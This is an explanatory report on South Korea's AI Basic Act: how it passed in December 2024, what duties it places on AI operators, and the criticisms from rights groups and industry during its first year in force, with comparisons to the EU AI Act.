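# South Korea's AI Basic Act: the dispute over its passage in December 2024 and its first year in force

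## How the AI Basic Act was passed and what it requires

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. The law's full title is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust. It combines state support for the AI industry with duties for companies that build AI or sell products based on it, and it made South Korea the second jurisdiction, after the European Union, with a comprehensive AI law. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which promoted the law and now enforces it, argued that the country needed a legal basis to compete in AI. Civil society groups objected that the Assembly had rushed through a law too weak to protect people from harm, while industry bodies complained that its duties were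 vague and would burden companies.

### From the first bill to entry into force

Lee Sang-min, a member of the 21st National Assembly, introduced the first general AI bill on 13 July 2020. That Assembly received 13 such bills before its term ended in May 2024, and all of them lapsed, according to *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (Yang, 2025), a study of the act and its gaps on social security. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC, 2025) records that a subcommittee of the Assembly's science committee had approved one text on 14 February 2023. The ministry later dropped that version's principle of "permit first, regulate later".

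Members of the 22nd Assembly started again in mid-2024 and introduced 21 bills. The science committee merged 19 of them into a single text. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a newsletter from a Seoul law firm, 5 of the 19 came from the ruling People Power Party, 12 from the opposition, and 2 from members of both sides jointly. All the ruling party's members signed Jung Jeom-sik's bill, one of the five, and APC treats it as in effect the government's own proposal.

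Yang classifies some of the bills as mainly promoting industry, others as mainly protecting basic rights, and many as mixing the two. Ruling-party and opposition members sponsored bills of both main types: Jung Hee-yong and Chung Dong-young for promoting industry, for example, and Bae Jun-young and Hwang Hee for protecting rights. In committee, members debated whether the title should refer to developing "the AI industry" or just "AI", and the shorter wording was adopted.

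The science committee unanimously approved the merged bill on 26 November 2024, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, then lifted it within hours, after the Assembly voted against it. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December. On 17 December, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which reviews other committees' bills before the final vote, took up the AI bill.

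Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that committee members wanted the law enacted promptly, but some questioned its exemption for defence AI. Park Jun-tae of the ruling party objected that the merged text gave the science ministry a power to investigate that was not in the original. A culture ministry official asked that the law require disclosure of lists of training data, and the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that the government had already settled the matter. The committee approved the bill, and the full Assembly passed it nine days later.

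Andrews writes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the government received the bill on 10 January 2025, which gave the acting president, Choi Sang-mok, 15 days to sign or veto it. The government promulgated the act on 21 January 2025. It took effect on 22 January 2026, along with its enforcement decree, a presidential decree that fills in details the act leaves open.

### Support for the industry

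Yang counts 43 articles on 13 pages in the act, compared with 113 articles on 144 pages in the EU's AI Act. About half of the Korean act's articles deal with planning, public institutions and support for industry.

Article 6 requires the science ministry to draw up a national AI plan every three years. A national AI committee chaired by the president must approve the plan. The government had launched the committee in September 2024, and the act gave it a statutory basis. The act as passed in 2024 limited the committee to 45 members, most of them from outside government. The committee can also recommend changes to laws and systems, and the ministry or agency concerned must then prepare a plan to carry them out, according to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington. A later amendment renamed the committee the National AI Strategy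 Committee and expanded its membership.

The first plan covers 2026 to 2028. The National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), or Korea AI Action Plan, aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. It sets out 12 fields of work, including computing infrastructure, skilled workers, regulatory reform, defence and the use of AI in public services.

Article 12 provides for an AI safety institute under the science ministry. The institute analyses risks, develops standards and methods for safety evaluation, and works with counterparts abroad. Article 11 also allows the ministry to designate a policy centre to study the social and economic effects of AI and advise on the plan.

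The Act's most concrete help for companies concerns data and computing power. The science ministry must develop policies covering training data from production to distribution. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, this includes funding projects that create such data and running a single system through which private firms can obtain it. Article 25 lets the government give administrative and financial support to people who build and operate AI data centres. Other articles cover research funding, technical standards, regional clusters, training and recruitment of specialists, and expansion abroad. Article 17 gives small and medium-sized companies priority for support.

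### Who bears the duties

The act regulates AI operators, meaning companies, organisations, individuals or government agencies that do business in AI. An operator is either a developer, which builds AI and supplies it, or a service operator, which offers products or services built on a developer's AI. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) gives OpenAI and the Korean internet company Naver as examples of developers. Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on top of AI models, would be a service operator. Someone who only makes a video with OpenAI's Sora and publishes it is a user.

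Users are the people or organisations that receive an AI product or service, and the operators' duties do not apply to them. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a user. Its patients are "affected persons", the act's term for people whose life, physical safety or basic rights an AI product or service significantly affects. According to *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide by the international law firm DLA Piper, Article 3(2) lets affected persons ask for a clear explanation of the logic behind an AI system's result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible.

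Location does not matter much. Article 4(1) extends the act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea.

### What counts as high-impact AI

The heaviest duties attach to high-impact AI. A system falls into this category if it may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights and if its use lies in one of eleven fields. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the full wording of the list. In brief, the fields are:

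- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- provision and use of health care services
- medical devices, including digital ones
- safe management of nuclear materials and facilities
- analysis of biometric information, such as faces or fingerprints, for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments or evaluations with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as those in hiring and lending
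- main operations of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checks on whether someone qualifies for a service
- student assessment in early childhood, primary and secondary education
- any other field that a presidential decree adds because of its significant impact on life, safety or basic rights

Article 33 requires operators to review for themselves, in advance, whether their systems are high-impact. If they are unsure, they can ask the science ministry to confirm.

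The act does not ban any use of AI outright, although other laws, such as those on privacy, still apply. The EU's act, by contrast, sorts AI into four levels of risk and prohibits the practices in the highest.

### Notice, labels and high-impact duties

Article 31(1) requires an operator that offers a product or service using high-impact or generative AI to tell users in advance that it runs on AI. The Act defines generative AI as systems that produce text, sound, images or other output by imitating the structure and characteristics of their input data. Yang traces this definition partly to the Biden administration's October 2023 executive order on AI.

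Article 31(2) also requires operators to label the output of generative AI as AI-generated. If they provide sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality, Article 31(3) requires a notice or label that users can clearly recognise. For artistic or creative works, the operator may place the label so that it does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. Under the ministry's guidance, the kind of label needed also depends on where the output goes, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a briefing for American exporters. A logo or pop-up may be enough inside a chatbot or a game, but content that people can download or share should carry a clearer label.

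For high-impact AI, Article 34 requires more. The operator must:

- set up and run a risk management plan
- set up and carry out a plan for explaining the AI's results, including the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data, within technical limits
- set up and run measures to protect users
- ensure that people oversee the system
- keep documents that show what it has done for safety and reliability

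The national AI committee can add further requirements.

Under Article 35, operators "shall endeavor" to assess in advance how their high-impact AI could affect basic rights. The assessment is not mandatory, but public bodies buying high-impact AI must give priority to products that have undergone one.

### Very large models and foreign companies

Article 32 covers AI systems trained with a large amount of computation, whatever field they are used in. The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) over the whole of training. According to DLA Piper, to fall under the article a system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a level of risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights.

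Operators of such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life. They must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

Article 36 may require a foreign operator with no address or office in South Korea to appoint a domestic representative. According to the International Trade Administration, the decree applies this requirement to a company that meets any one of three thresholds: total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year; AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year; or an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year. A company may also need a representative if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order to stop or correct a breach. The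 representative submits the safety results for very large models, handles requests to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports the operator's safety and reliability measures.

### The defence exclusion

Article 4(2) exempts AI for national defence or national security from the act if a presidential decree designates it, even if the system would otherwise count as high-impact. Future of Privacy Forum describes the exemption as covering systems developed and deployed exclusively for these purposes, but the text that Yang quotes has no word like "exclusively". The difference would matter for a system with both military and civilian uses.

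The science minister defended the exclusion in the Judiciary Committee, saying that this was a basic law and that the Assembly could pass a separate law for defence if necessary.

### Investigations and fines

Article 40 allows the science ministry to open a fact-finding investigation when it finds or suspects certain breaches, or when someone reports one. The ministry can demand data from the operator, enter the operator's premises and examine the operator's records. If it confirms a breach, it can order the operator to stop or correct it.

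The maximum administrative fine under Article 43 is 30 million won, about $20,700 at the early 2025 exchange rate. Only three breaches can be fined: failing to give users advance notice under Article 31(1), failing to appoint a domestic representative, and failing to obey an order that follows an investigation. For most of the other duties, the ministry has to investigate and issue an order before it can fine anyone. The table is based on Shin & Kim's lists of breaches that can be investigated or fined.

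| Duty | Listed as a subject of investigation? | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of AI use, Art. 31(1) | No | Yes, without a prior order |
| Labels on generated content, Art. 31(2) and (3) | Yes | Only for ignoring an order |
| Safety measures for very large models, Art. 32 | Yes | Only for ignoring an order |
| Review of whether a system is high-impact, Art. 33 | No | None |
| High-impact duties, Art. 34 | Yes | Only for ignoring an order |
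| Impact assessment, Art. 35 | No | None |
| Domestic representative, Art. 36 | No | Yes, without a prior order |

The ministry is generally holding back both investigations and fines for at least the first year.

### An example: software that scores job applicants

Suppose a company in Seoul sells employers a program that reads job applications and scores each applicant. Under the Act, the company is a developer if it trained the scoring model itself, or a service operator if it built the program on another firm's model. Either way, it must meet the duties on high-impact AI.

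The company must first review whether its program is high-impact under Article 33. It probably is, because hiring is one of the listed fields and a score that helps decide who gets a job can significantly affect an applicant's rights. The company can ask the ministry to confirm this.

The provider must then tell its users, the employers, that the product runs on AI. Applicants never buy or receive the program, so they are affected persons rather than users, and the duty of advance notice in Article 31(1) does not extend to them. They do have the right under Article 3(2) to ask for an explanation of the score.

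Article 34 creates most of the work for the company. It needs a plan for managing risks, such as the program marking down applicants from a particular group. It needs a way to explain which criteria drive a score and, in outline, what data it used to train the model. It must also protect users, provide for human oversight and keep records of all this. It should also try to assess the program's effect on basic rights, and will have a commercial reason to do so if it hopes to sell to government agencies.

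If the program also writes a summary of each applicant with generative AI, the company must label the summary as AI output. Article 32 would apply only if the system passed the computing threshold and met the decree's other criteria. A company selling the same program without an office in South Korea would need a domestic representative only if it met one of the conditions in the decree. The Personal Information Protection Act, the country's general privacy law, still governs the applicants' data, and where the two laws overlap the company must follow the stricter requirement, according to Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer whom Andrews interviewed.

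If the company never wrote a risk management plan, the ministry could investigate and order it to produce one. The ministry could fine the company, up to 30 million won, only if it refused. If the company had instead failed to tell employers that the program used AI, the ministry could fine it up to the same amount without first issuing an order.

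## The case for passing it quickly, and the charge of haste

When the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, the Ministry of Science and ICT presented it as a step in an international race. The ministry argued that AI now mattered to national security as well as the economy, and that leading countries were writing rules that favoured themselves, citing the American executive order of October 2023 and the EU's AI Act. It said South Korea therefore needed a general law to make its industry more competitive and give people grounds to trust AI. Yoo Sang-im, the science minister, called the act a milestone on South Korea's way to becoming one of the world's top three AI powers.

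In April 2024, shortly before the previous Assembly's term ended, the ministry was already urging members to pass the version of the law then pending, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*.

### A legal basis for support, and certainty for companies

Jo In-cheol, a Democratic Party member from the south-western city of Gwangju, made an AI bill his first in the new Assembly. He argued in June 2024 that South Korea had too little AI law for the government to support the industry properly or to regulate it, as The Asia Business Daily's *Laying the Foundation for the Advancement of South Korea's AI Industry* reports. His city had a direct interest. Gwangju had invested 426.5 billion won (about $290 million) in an AI cluster since 2020 and planned a further project worth 900 billion won by 2029, according to The Asia Business Daily's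 *Jo Incheol*. The city had asked for a legal basis for administrative and financial support, and Jo considered its inclusion in the act a significant achievement.

Kwon Chil-seung, another Democratic Party sponsor and a former minister for small businesses and startups, was more concerned with uncertainty. In an August 2024 interview with The Asia Business Daily (*Kwon Chil-seung, Democratic Party Lawmaker Who Proposed the 'AI Basic Act'*), he said that having no rules was a much greater risk than small differences over their content. He said the Assembly should pass the most reasonable law it could and revise it quickly if circumstances changed. He compared AI to a kitchen knife, since the law forbids people to threaten others with one but does not try to control how knives are made. The act goes further than this comparison because it also places duties on developers.

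Yoo made the same case to investors. Andrews quotes him as saying that the act would help resolve uncertainty for companies and stimulate large-scale public and private investment. The ministry's statement did not include an estimate of how much investment the lack of a law had held back.

The ruling People Power Party put more weight on promoting the industry, and the Democratic Party more on safety, but both wanted a law. Ahn Cheol-soo and Kim Sung-won of the ruling party introduced bills with the same title as Jo's, on fostering the AI industry and securing trust. The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024), a report on the science committee's hearing of 24 September, shows their party's stress on promotion.

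Several experts at that hearing favoured a short law. Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research institute, recommended a minimal set of standards that the Assembly could amend as public discussion continued. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, wanted the act to state only the most basic principles and leave detailed rules to each sector. Passing a law early carries less risk if it settles few questions and later laws can correct it.

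Some companies agreed. Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI startup FortyTwoMaru, told The Asia Business Daily (*Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*) that quick passage was right and that detailed talks on copyright and portrait rights should follow. An unnamed industry official was more guarded, saying that companies had few objections to an act with only basic content but would react badly if the follow-up policies turned into regulation.

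The backers also pointed to the year between promulgation and entry into force, in which the ministry would write the detailed rules. The ministry promised the decree and guidelines for the first half of 2025. But the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) that the ministry released its first draft of the decree on 8 September and opened the formal 40-day consultation on 12 November. That consultation ended about a month before the act took effect, so companies had no settled rules for most of the year they had to prepare.

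### Following the EU without copying it

The ministry took pride in South Korea being the second in the world to pass a general AI law. Kyoungsic Min, the privacy lawyer whom Andrews interviewed, thought the law's duties on risk management and human oversight were similar to those in the EU's act, but considered the Korean law less stringent for now. Seth Hays of the consultancy APAC GATES told Andrews that he saw no "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to other countries. He thought the Korean act dealt with more immediate concerns, such as labelling AI-generated content, and expected its guidance to be friendly to industry.

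Yang places the act between a European model built around basic rights and an American one built around industrial growth, but somewhat closer to the American. ITIF calls it the first law to combine a national AI strategy, industrial promotion and regulation. According to the Stimson Center, Korean lawmakers have said that 80 to 90% of the act concerns promotion. That figure looks too high, since planning and promotion take up only about half of the act's articles.

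The Assembly also left out the EU's most restrictive feature, a list of prohibited uses. It did so because companies feared excessive regulation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill, 'Green Light'*. The backers thus used the EU's example far more as a reason to have a law than as a guide to its contents.

Oh Byoung-il, president of the digital rights group Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, rejects the race argument altogether. In an article for APC, he wrote that the celebrations over second place were part of a global "race to the bottom" in regulation. The ministry's case also lost one of its two foreign examples in January 2025, the month after the vote, when President Trump revoked the American executive order.

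### How long the Assembly deliberated

Oh objects to the procedure because the review subcommittee held only two meetings on a bill with many disputed points. He does not oppose having a law, or having one soon. Employers already used AI in hiring, and the police were testing cameras meant to predict crime. Rights groups therefore wanted rules soon, but they objected to the Assembly rushing to settle them.

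The best evidence for the charge is The Asia Business Daily's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*, published on 25 November 2024, a month before the final vote. According to the article, the subcommittee met at 10 a.m. on 21 November and finished five hours later, having approved the AI bill, the repeal of a law on mobile phone subsidies, and a digital inclusion bill. That same day the ministry added Article 40, which gave it the power to open fact-finding investigations. It told members it needed the power for cases such as deepfake crimes, and they reportedly accepted the article with little discussion.

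According to the same report, members of the two parties had discussed the bill only once before, on 3 September. The committee had spent 18 to 20 November on a confirmation hearing for the head of the broadcaster KBS, and some members' staff then worked through the night to prepare for the subcommittee. One aide complained that the new article let the state investigate companies whenever it liked, even though the law was meant to promote them. Another said fights over broadcasting pushed policy work aside.

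People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), a civic watchdog, said on 22 November that it doubted members could have discussed the bill properly in "one or two non-transparent reviews".

The ministry replied that the country had debated the law for more than four years, since the first bill of July 2020. The debate was a little older than that. *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation* (Park, 2020) reported that a member of the Assembly had introduced a bill to promote the AI industry in November 2019, and that the National Human Rights Commission responded by asking the Assembly to build rights protections into such laws.

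Those years affected the result. The 2020 bill stalled partly because critics thought it put industry ahead of protecting citizens, according to the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*. Rights groups then fought the "permit first, regulate later" principle until the ministry dropped it. They also secured the article on impact assessments and a definition of affected persons.

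But the four years went mostly into earlier bills and the general question of how far to regulate. PSPD said that even the previous Assembly's deliberations had amounted to the chair announcing the item and a few rounds of questions. The merged text was new in November 2024, and the ministry added Article 40 on the day of the subcommittee's vote. By comparison, the EU's institutions took more than two and a half years between the Commission's proposal in April 2021 and a political agreement in December 2023, and they amended the text along the way as products such as ChatGPT appeared. The charge of haste is well founded for Article 40 but weaker for the broad design of the law, which members and outside experts had argued over for years.

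### Whether lobbying explains the speed

Jang Yeo-kyung, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, a research group that works with Jinbonet, makes a more serious accusation. In *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), an interview about the rights of affected persons, she said that most of the 19 bills came from members of the subcommittee that would review them and differed only slightly from one another. In the previous Assembly, she said, members of another committee introduced several nearly identical bills on the insurance business, which gave the industry alternatives if one version failed. She believes the AI bills were part of the same lobbying strategy.

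This is Jang's interpretation, and she offers no document or witness for it. Some of her account also conflicts with newspaper reports. She recalls that lawmakers had already introduced 19 bills when civil society groups had their own draft ready in August 2024. The Asia Business Daily counted six at the start of that month, and The Korea Times counted ten in late September.

Her point about sponsorship is more plausible. Shin & Kim list Choi Min-hee, who chaired the science committee and called for a single merged bill, among the 19 sponsors. Yet members often introduce bills in their own committee's field, and they could have reused text from the previous Assembly without a lobbyist's help. The bills also seem to have varied more than Jang suggests. The Korea Times reported that, of the ten bills members had introduced by late September, those from the ruling party focused on industrial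 development and technical support, while those from the opposition focused on trustworthiness, ethical principles and management systems. No sponsor or ministry official appears to have publicly answered her accusation.

The Act has no list of prohibited uses, which shows that companies influenced the text. But the ministry added an investigation power that they disliked.

In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, an interview from June 2026, Jang complains more broadly that the science ministry's process excluded civil society and that nobody consulted the Human Rights Commission, even though the act provides for assessments of AI's effects on basic rights. Civil society groups had little part in writing the text, but "excluded" is too strong for the public part of the process, because Yoo Seung-ik, PSPD's deputy director, spoke at the September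 hearing and asked for effective enforcement measures.

### Martial law and the timetable

The martial law crisis probably doesn't explain the act's speed, because the bill was already moving quickly before Yoon declared martial law, three weeks before the Assembly passed it. The two main parties' policy chiefs agreed on the act on 13 November, the subcommittee approved it eight days later, and the full committee followed on 26 November. Yoo (2024) already thought it highly likely then that the bill would become law before the end of the year, according to *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex.

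On 3 December, the news site My Daily reported that the Judiciary Committee was due to take up the bill on 9 December and the full Assembly on 10 December. Yoon declared martial law late that evening. The committee considered the bill on 17 December, eight days later than planned, and the Assembly held the final vote on 26 December, sixteen days late. The crisis therefore did not bring the vote forward and probably delayed it.

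The political upheaval could still have distracted the public. Oh notes that the act passed peacefully during it, under the slogan of "cooperation for people's livelihood". Jang says its passage while members were fighting over impeachment shows how powerful its lobby was. Neither cites figures on press coverage or public opinion before and after 3 December, so distraction is possible but unproven.

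There is also some evidence that public attention would have made little difference. PSPD and the press had criticised the subcommittee's work in November, before the crisis, and the full committee still approved the bill unanimously within days. Jang says a later bill on data centres moved just as fast. Her coalition learned of it only after the subcommittee had finished its review, and the Assembly passed it within days. If her account is right, the speed was due more to how the Assembly and the science ministry handle AI bills than to martial law.

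### The Judiciary Committee hearing

The crisis sharpened the debate in one respect. At the Judiciary Committee's hearing on 17 December, Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party attacked the exclusion for defence and national security. He said it amounted to "broadly excluding everything" because a presidential decree would define its scope. He reminded the committee that someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during what he called the recent insurrection, and asked whether AI could be used for the same purpose under this clause. He also asked whether the government had considered any safeguard against that, and suggested classifying defence AI as high-impact.

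Yoo answered that a separate law could cover defence if necessary. When Kim pressed him, he repeated that matters needing their own rules belonged in later bills, according to Asia Business Daily. His answer fit the case for a minimal law but did not address Kim's worry. The government could exclude systems by decree as soon as the act took effect, while the safeguards would depend on a statute nobody had yet drafted.

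Park Jun-tae, of the ruling party, objected to Article 40 on procedural grounds similar to the rights groups'. He called it undesirable to write into a merged bill a power that the original bills did not contain.

The third dispute was between two ministries. Jeong Hyang-mi, head of the culture ministry's copyright bureau, asked for a fourth paragraph in the transparency article that would make companies disclose a list of the data used to train generative AI. She stressed that she was asking only for the list. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party called the request unacceptable and said it was unnecessary because special provisions in other laws take precedence over the act. Yoo told the committee that Han Duck-soo, the prime minister and acting president, had settled the question that morning, before the committee could discuss it, and suggested that Jeong had bypassed her superiors.

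None of the three objections changed the bill. Members still wanted prompt enactment, and the committee approved the text the same day. Almost two years later, in November 2026, the government was still planning the separate law on defence and security, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026).

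## Objections to the content from rights groups and from industry

Rights groups and industry bodies both objected to the part of the AI Basic Act that regulates companies, but for opposite reasons.

### What the rights groups asked for

On 31 October 2024, Jinbonet, PSPD, the Institute for Digital Rights and the lawyers' group Minbyun set out their position on the 11 AI bills then before the Assembly in a joint opinion, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024). The science committee merged the bills a month later, so some of the groups' objections no longer apply. For example, most of the bills had no penalty for companies that neglected their duties on high-risk AI, but the act allows fines. Oh's article for APC, written after the vote, lists the main objections that remained.

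The science ministry had argued that AI was still at an early stage and needed as little regulation as possible. The groups answered with two cases from late 2023. KB Kookmin Bank had dismissed 240 call-centre workers at once after introducing an AI service, and an industrial robot had mistaken a worker for a box and crushed him to death. None of the duties the groups proposed would have stopped the bank from cutting staff. The robot case is more relevant to their proposals, because they wanted the law to treat AI in machinery subject to safety inspections as high-risk.

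They also doubted that the industry needed a new law to receive support. An existing law on digitalisation provided a basis for support, and the ministry had budgeted about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025. They thought an AI law should mainly reduce risks, assign responsibility and give redress to people who are harmed.

### Banned uses and high-impact fields

Of the 11 bills, only Kwon Chil-seung's provided for banned uses, and it left the government to choose them by decree. The groups wanted the law itself to name them. They cited practices that the EU prohibits or restricts, including social credit scoring, databases of faces collected from the internet, and predictive policing. They argued that companies would resist a ban more strongly once they had built such systems, and that letting them develop products the country might later outlaw would hurt the industry.

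The best reply is that other laws, especially the privacy law, already limit some of these uses. But those laws have not always prevented abuses. For example, an immigration control project at Incheon Airport gave AI developers facial recognition data without the consent of the people concerned, according to *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report that Jang and Oh helped write.

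The groups also thought the list of high-risk fields was too short and suggested adding emotion recognition, immigration and asylum, court decisions, elections, and biometric identification outside criminal investigations. The final list names none of these, although its entry on decisions by public bodies may cover some of them. It does include student assessment, which was missing from Jung Jeom-sik's bill. The government can add more fields by decree, but the groups wanted them in the statute because a high-risk classification brings heavy duties.

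### Where the duties stop

The joint opinion asked whether a hospital that diagnoses patients with AI would be an operator or a user. This matters because users do not have operators' duties. In her January 2026 interview, Jang used a similar example to explain what she considers the act's biggest problem.

Suppose Microsoft develops a general-purpose model, and KT, a Korean telecoms company, buys it and adapts it to the local market. A hospital then buys KT's product and uses it to help decide which patients need surgery and in what order to admit them.

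- Microsoft is a developer. It must meet the act's safety duties for very large models if its model passes the computing threshold and meets the other criteria.
- KT is also an AI operator. If its product is high-impact, KT bears the Article 34 duties, such as planning how to explain results and keeping records. It must also tell the hospital that the product runs on AI.
- The hospital is a user, and here the duties stop. The act does not require it to tell patients about the AI, explain a result to them or document how it used the product.
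- The patient is an affected person, but has no direct dealings with KT.

Jang says the same gap already appears in hiring. When someone asked a public institution why it had rejected an applicant, it replied that it had bought the program from another company, which had given the applicant a B.

According to Jang, the rationale for the exemption is that users merely adopt technology made by others. This is partly fair, since a small clinic cannot examine or repair a model it did not build, and extra duties might discourage it from using AI at all. But the hospital controls things that KT cannot, such as whether a doctor checks the result and whether patients know about the AI.

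The joint opinion proposed requiring such organisations to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, manage the data they enter, report accidents, and inform the people affected. These duties mostly concern matters within their control. Kim Woo-young's bill was the only one of the 11 to distinguish clearly between companies that supply AI and organisations that run it in their own work. The groups supported that distinction, but the act did not adopt it.

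### Remedies for affected persons

Oh welcomes the definition of affected persons but says the act gives them no rights or remedies. That claim is slightly too strong, since Article 3(2) lets them ask for an explanation, though the ministry cannot fine anyone simply for refusing to give one. Jang says the act defines affected persons and refers to them in a basic principle but has no specific provisions to protect them.

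Rights groups wanted people to be able to challenge or refuse a decision made with AI, and to complain to a regulator. Hwang Hee's bill gave users the right to receive an explanation, to object or refuse, and to request relevant documents. The groups pointed out that "users" might not include someone whose welfare claim an AI system had assessed.

The Personal Information Protection Act fills part of the gap. According to Chang and colleagues, its Article 37-2 lets people refuse, or demand an explanation of, a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. This would probably not help Jang's patient if a doctor considered the AI's result before deciding on treatment. The article also excludes automated decisions that public authorities make under the general law on administration; people must challenge those decisions through the usual administrative procedures.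 The patient could still sue for damages, but Jang notes that victims find it very hard to prove what caused their injury.

### Fines, training data and defence

In 2024 the ministry told the groups that penalties required social consensus. The groups asked whether the bills' other provisions did not require it too. The act's maximum fine is 30 million won, and Oh calls the penalties inadequate. Obeying an order to stop a breach could cost a company far more than that, but the fine for ignoring the order has the same limit.

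The groups also wanted developers of general-purpose models to publish an overview of their training data and explain how they had dealt with copyright and personal information. They argued that people whose work or data a company had used would otherwise have no way to respond. The act requires operators of high-impact AI to plan how they will explain the training data in general terms, but it contains no general duty to publish an overview.

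A related objection was that the bills focused on generative AI. A general-purpose model can also make predictions and support decisions, so rules about labelling its text or images cover only some of its uses. Article 32 goes beyond labelling, but it applies only to very large models.

Oh calls the exclusion of defence and national security AI a "toxic clause". Yang records that Lee Geon-tae, a member of the Judiciary Committee, said the exclusion seemed to remove half of what the act covered. Kim Kyung-man, a ministry official, replied that the EU's act did not cover national security either. That is true, but the EU's exclusion applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or security purposes, a limit the Korean text lacks.

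### What the groups say they won

Jang names three gains: the removal of "permit first, regulate later", the article on impact assessments, and the definition of affected persons.

The "permit first" principle would have favoured letting companies launch AI products before the government decided whether to restrict them. Bills by Kim Sung-won and Kim Woo-young revived it in 2024, after the ministry had dropped it. Keeping it out of the act was a gain, because companies could have cited it to oppose later rules.

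The impact assessment is weaker than the groups wanted. Under Lee Hun-gi's bill, companies only had to try to carry one out. The groups asked the Assembly to make it compulsory at least for businesses using high-risk AI, as the National Human Rights Commission had recommended, but the act kept the voluntary version. Jang also criticises the ministry's draft rules for limiting the assessment to rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination and leaving out social rights such as the rights to work and health.

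Jang admits that the definition of affected persons does not protect anyone by itself. She values it because people such as patients and job applicants can learn from it that they have a claim to rights.

The final text also reflects a request she does not mention. The groups had objected to regulating "high-risk-area AI", since not every system used in a risky field is dangerous. To fall into the act's version of this category, a system must be used in a listed field and be one that could have a significant impact.

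### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The groups repeatedly used the EU's act as their standard. The table compares the Korean act with the EU act as adopted in 2024. The EU has since postponed parts of its act.

| | EU AI Act | AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Several, including social scoring and some predictive policing | None |
| Organisations that use high-risk AI in their own work | Must follow instructions, oversee and monitor the system, and often inform the people affected | No operators' duties if they are users |
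| General-purpose models | Technical documentation and a public summary of training data; further testing for the riskiest models | No separate category; safety duties for some very large models |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $20,700) |

The EU's 7% limit applies to banned uses, which have no equivalent in the Korean act. For most other breaches, the EU maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of 1 trillion won, 3% would be 30 billion won, a thousand times the Korean maximum.

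The EU's act also provides remedies. According to the joint opinion, Article 85 lets people complain to a supervisory authority, and Article 86 gives those affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation.

### The internet companies' case

The Korea Internet Corporations Association, a trade body, took the opposite view. On 31 December 2024, five days after the vote, its research institute published a paper titled "Promotion Laws That Block Industry". Asia Business Daily summarises the paper's argument in *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*.

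The first complaint in the paper was that companies could not tell whether the act's heavier duties would apply to them. A "significant impact" on life, safety or basic rights is hard to judge early in a product's development, and the act gives no specific standards. An industry official made the same complaint to My Daily before the vote and asked for concrete criteria, such as a model's type and size.

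The draft enforcement decree of September 2025 gave the ministry 30 days, or longer in complex cases, to answer a company that asked whether its system was high-impact. The company could then request a second review. This procedure helps a company with a finished product more than one still deciding what to build. ITIF adds that neither the act nor the draft said whether a company must repeat its own review after a major update.

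The association also said that risk assessments, certification and advance impact evaluations would cost too much and delay new products. Under the act, certification is voluntary and companies only have to try to assess the impact on basic rights, but they must manage the risks of high-impact AI. The newspaper's summary includes no estimate of the costs.

Other companies worried about labelling. My Daily reported that watermarks would require new technology and add running costs, a particular burden for small firms. Companies also feared overlapping rules, because the broadcasting regulator was planning its own law to protect AI users.

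The association also objected to Article 40, which it thought gave the government too much power because a simple complaint could lead to an investigation. The draft decree partly addressed this concern. According to the Korean version of ITIF's report, the ministry could decline to investigate if it already had enough evidence, or if a complaint was frivolous or meant to obstruct its work.

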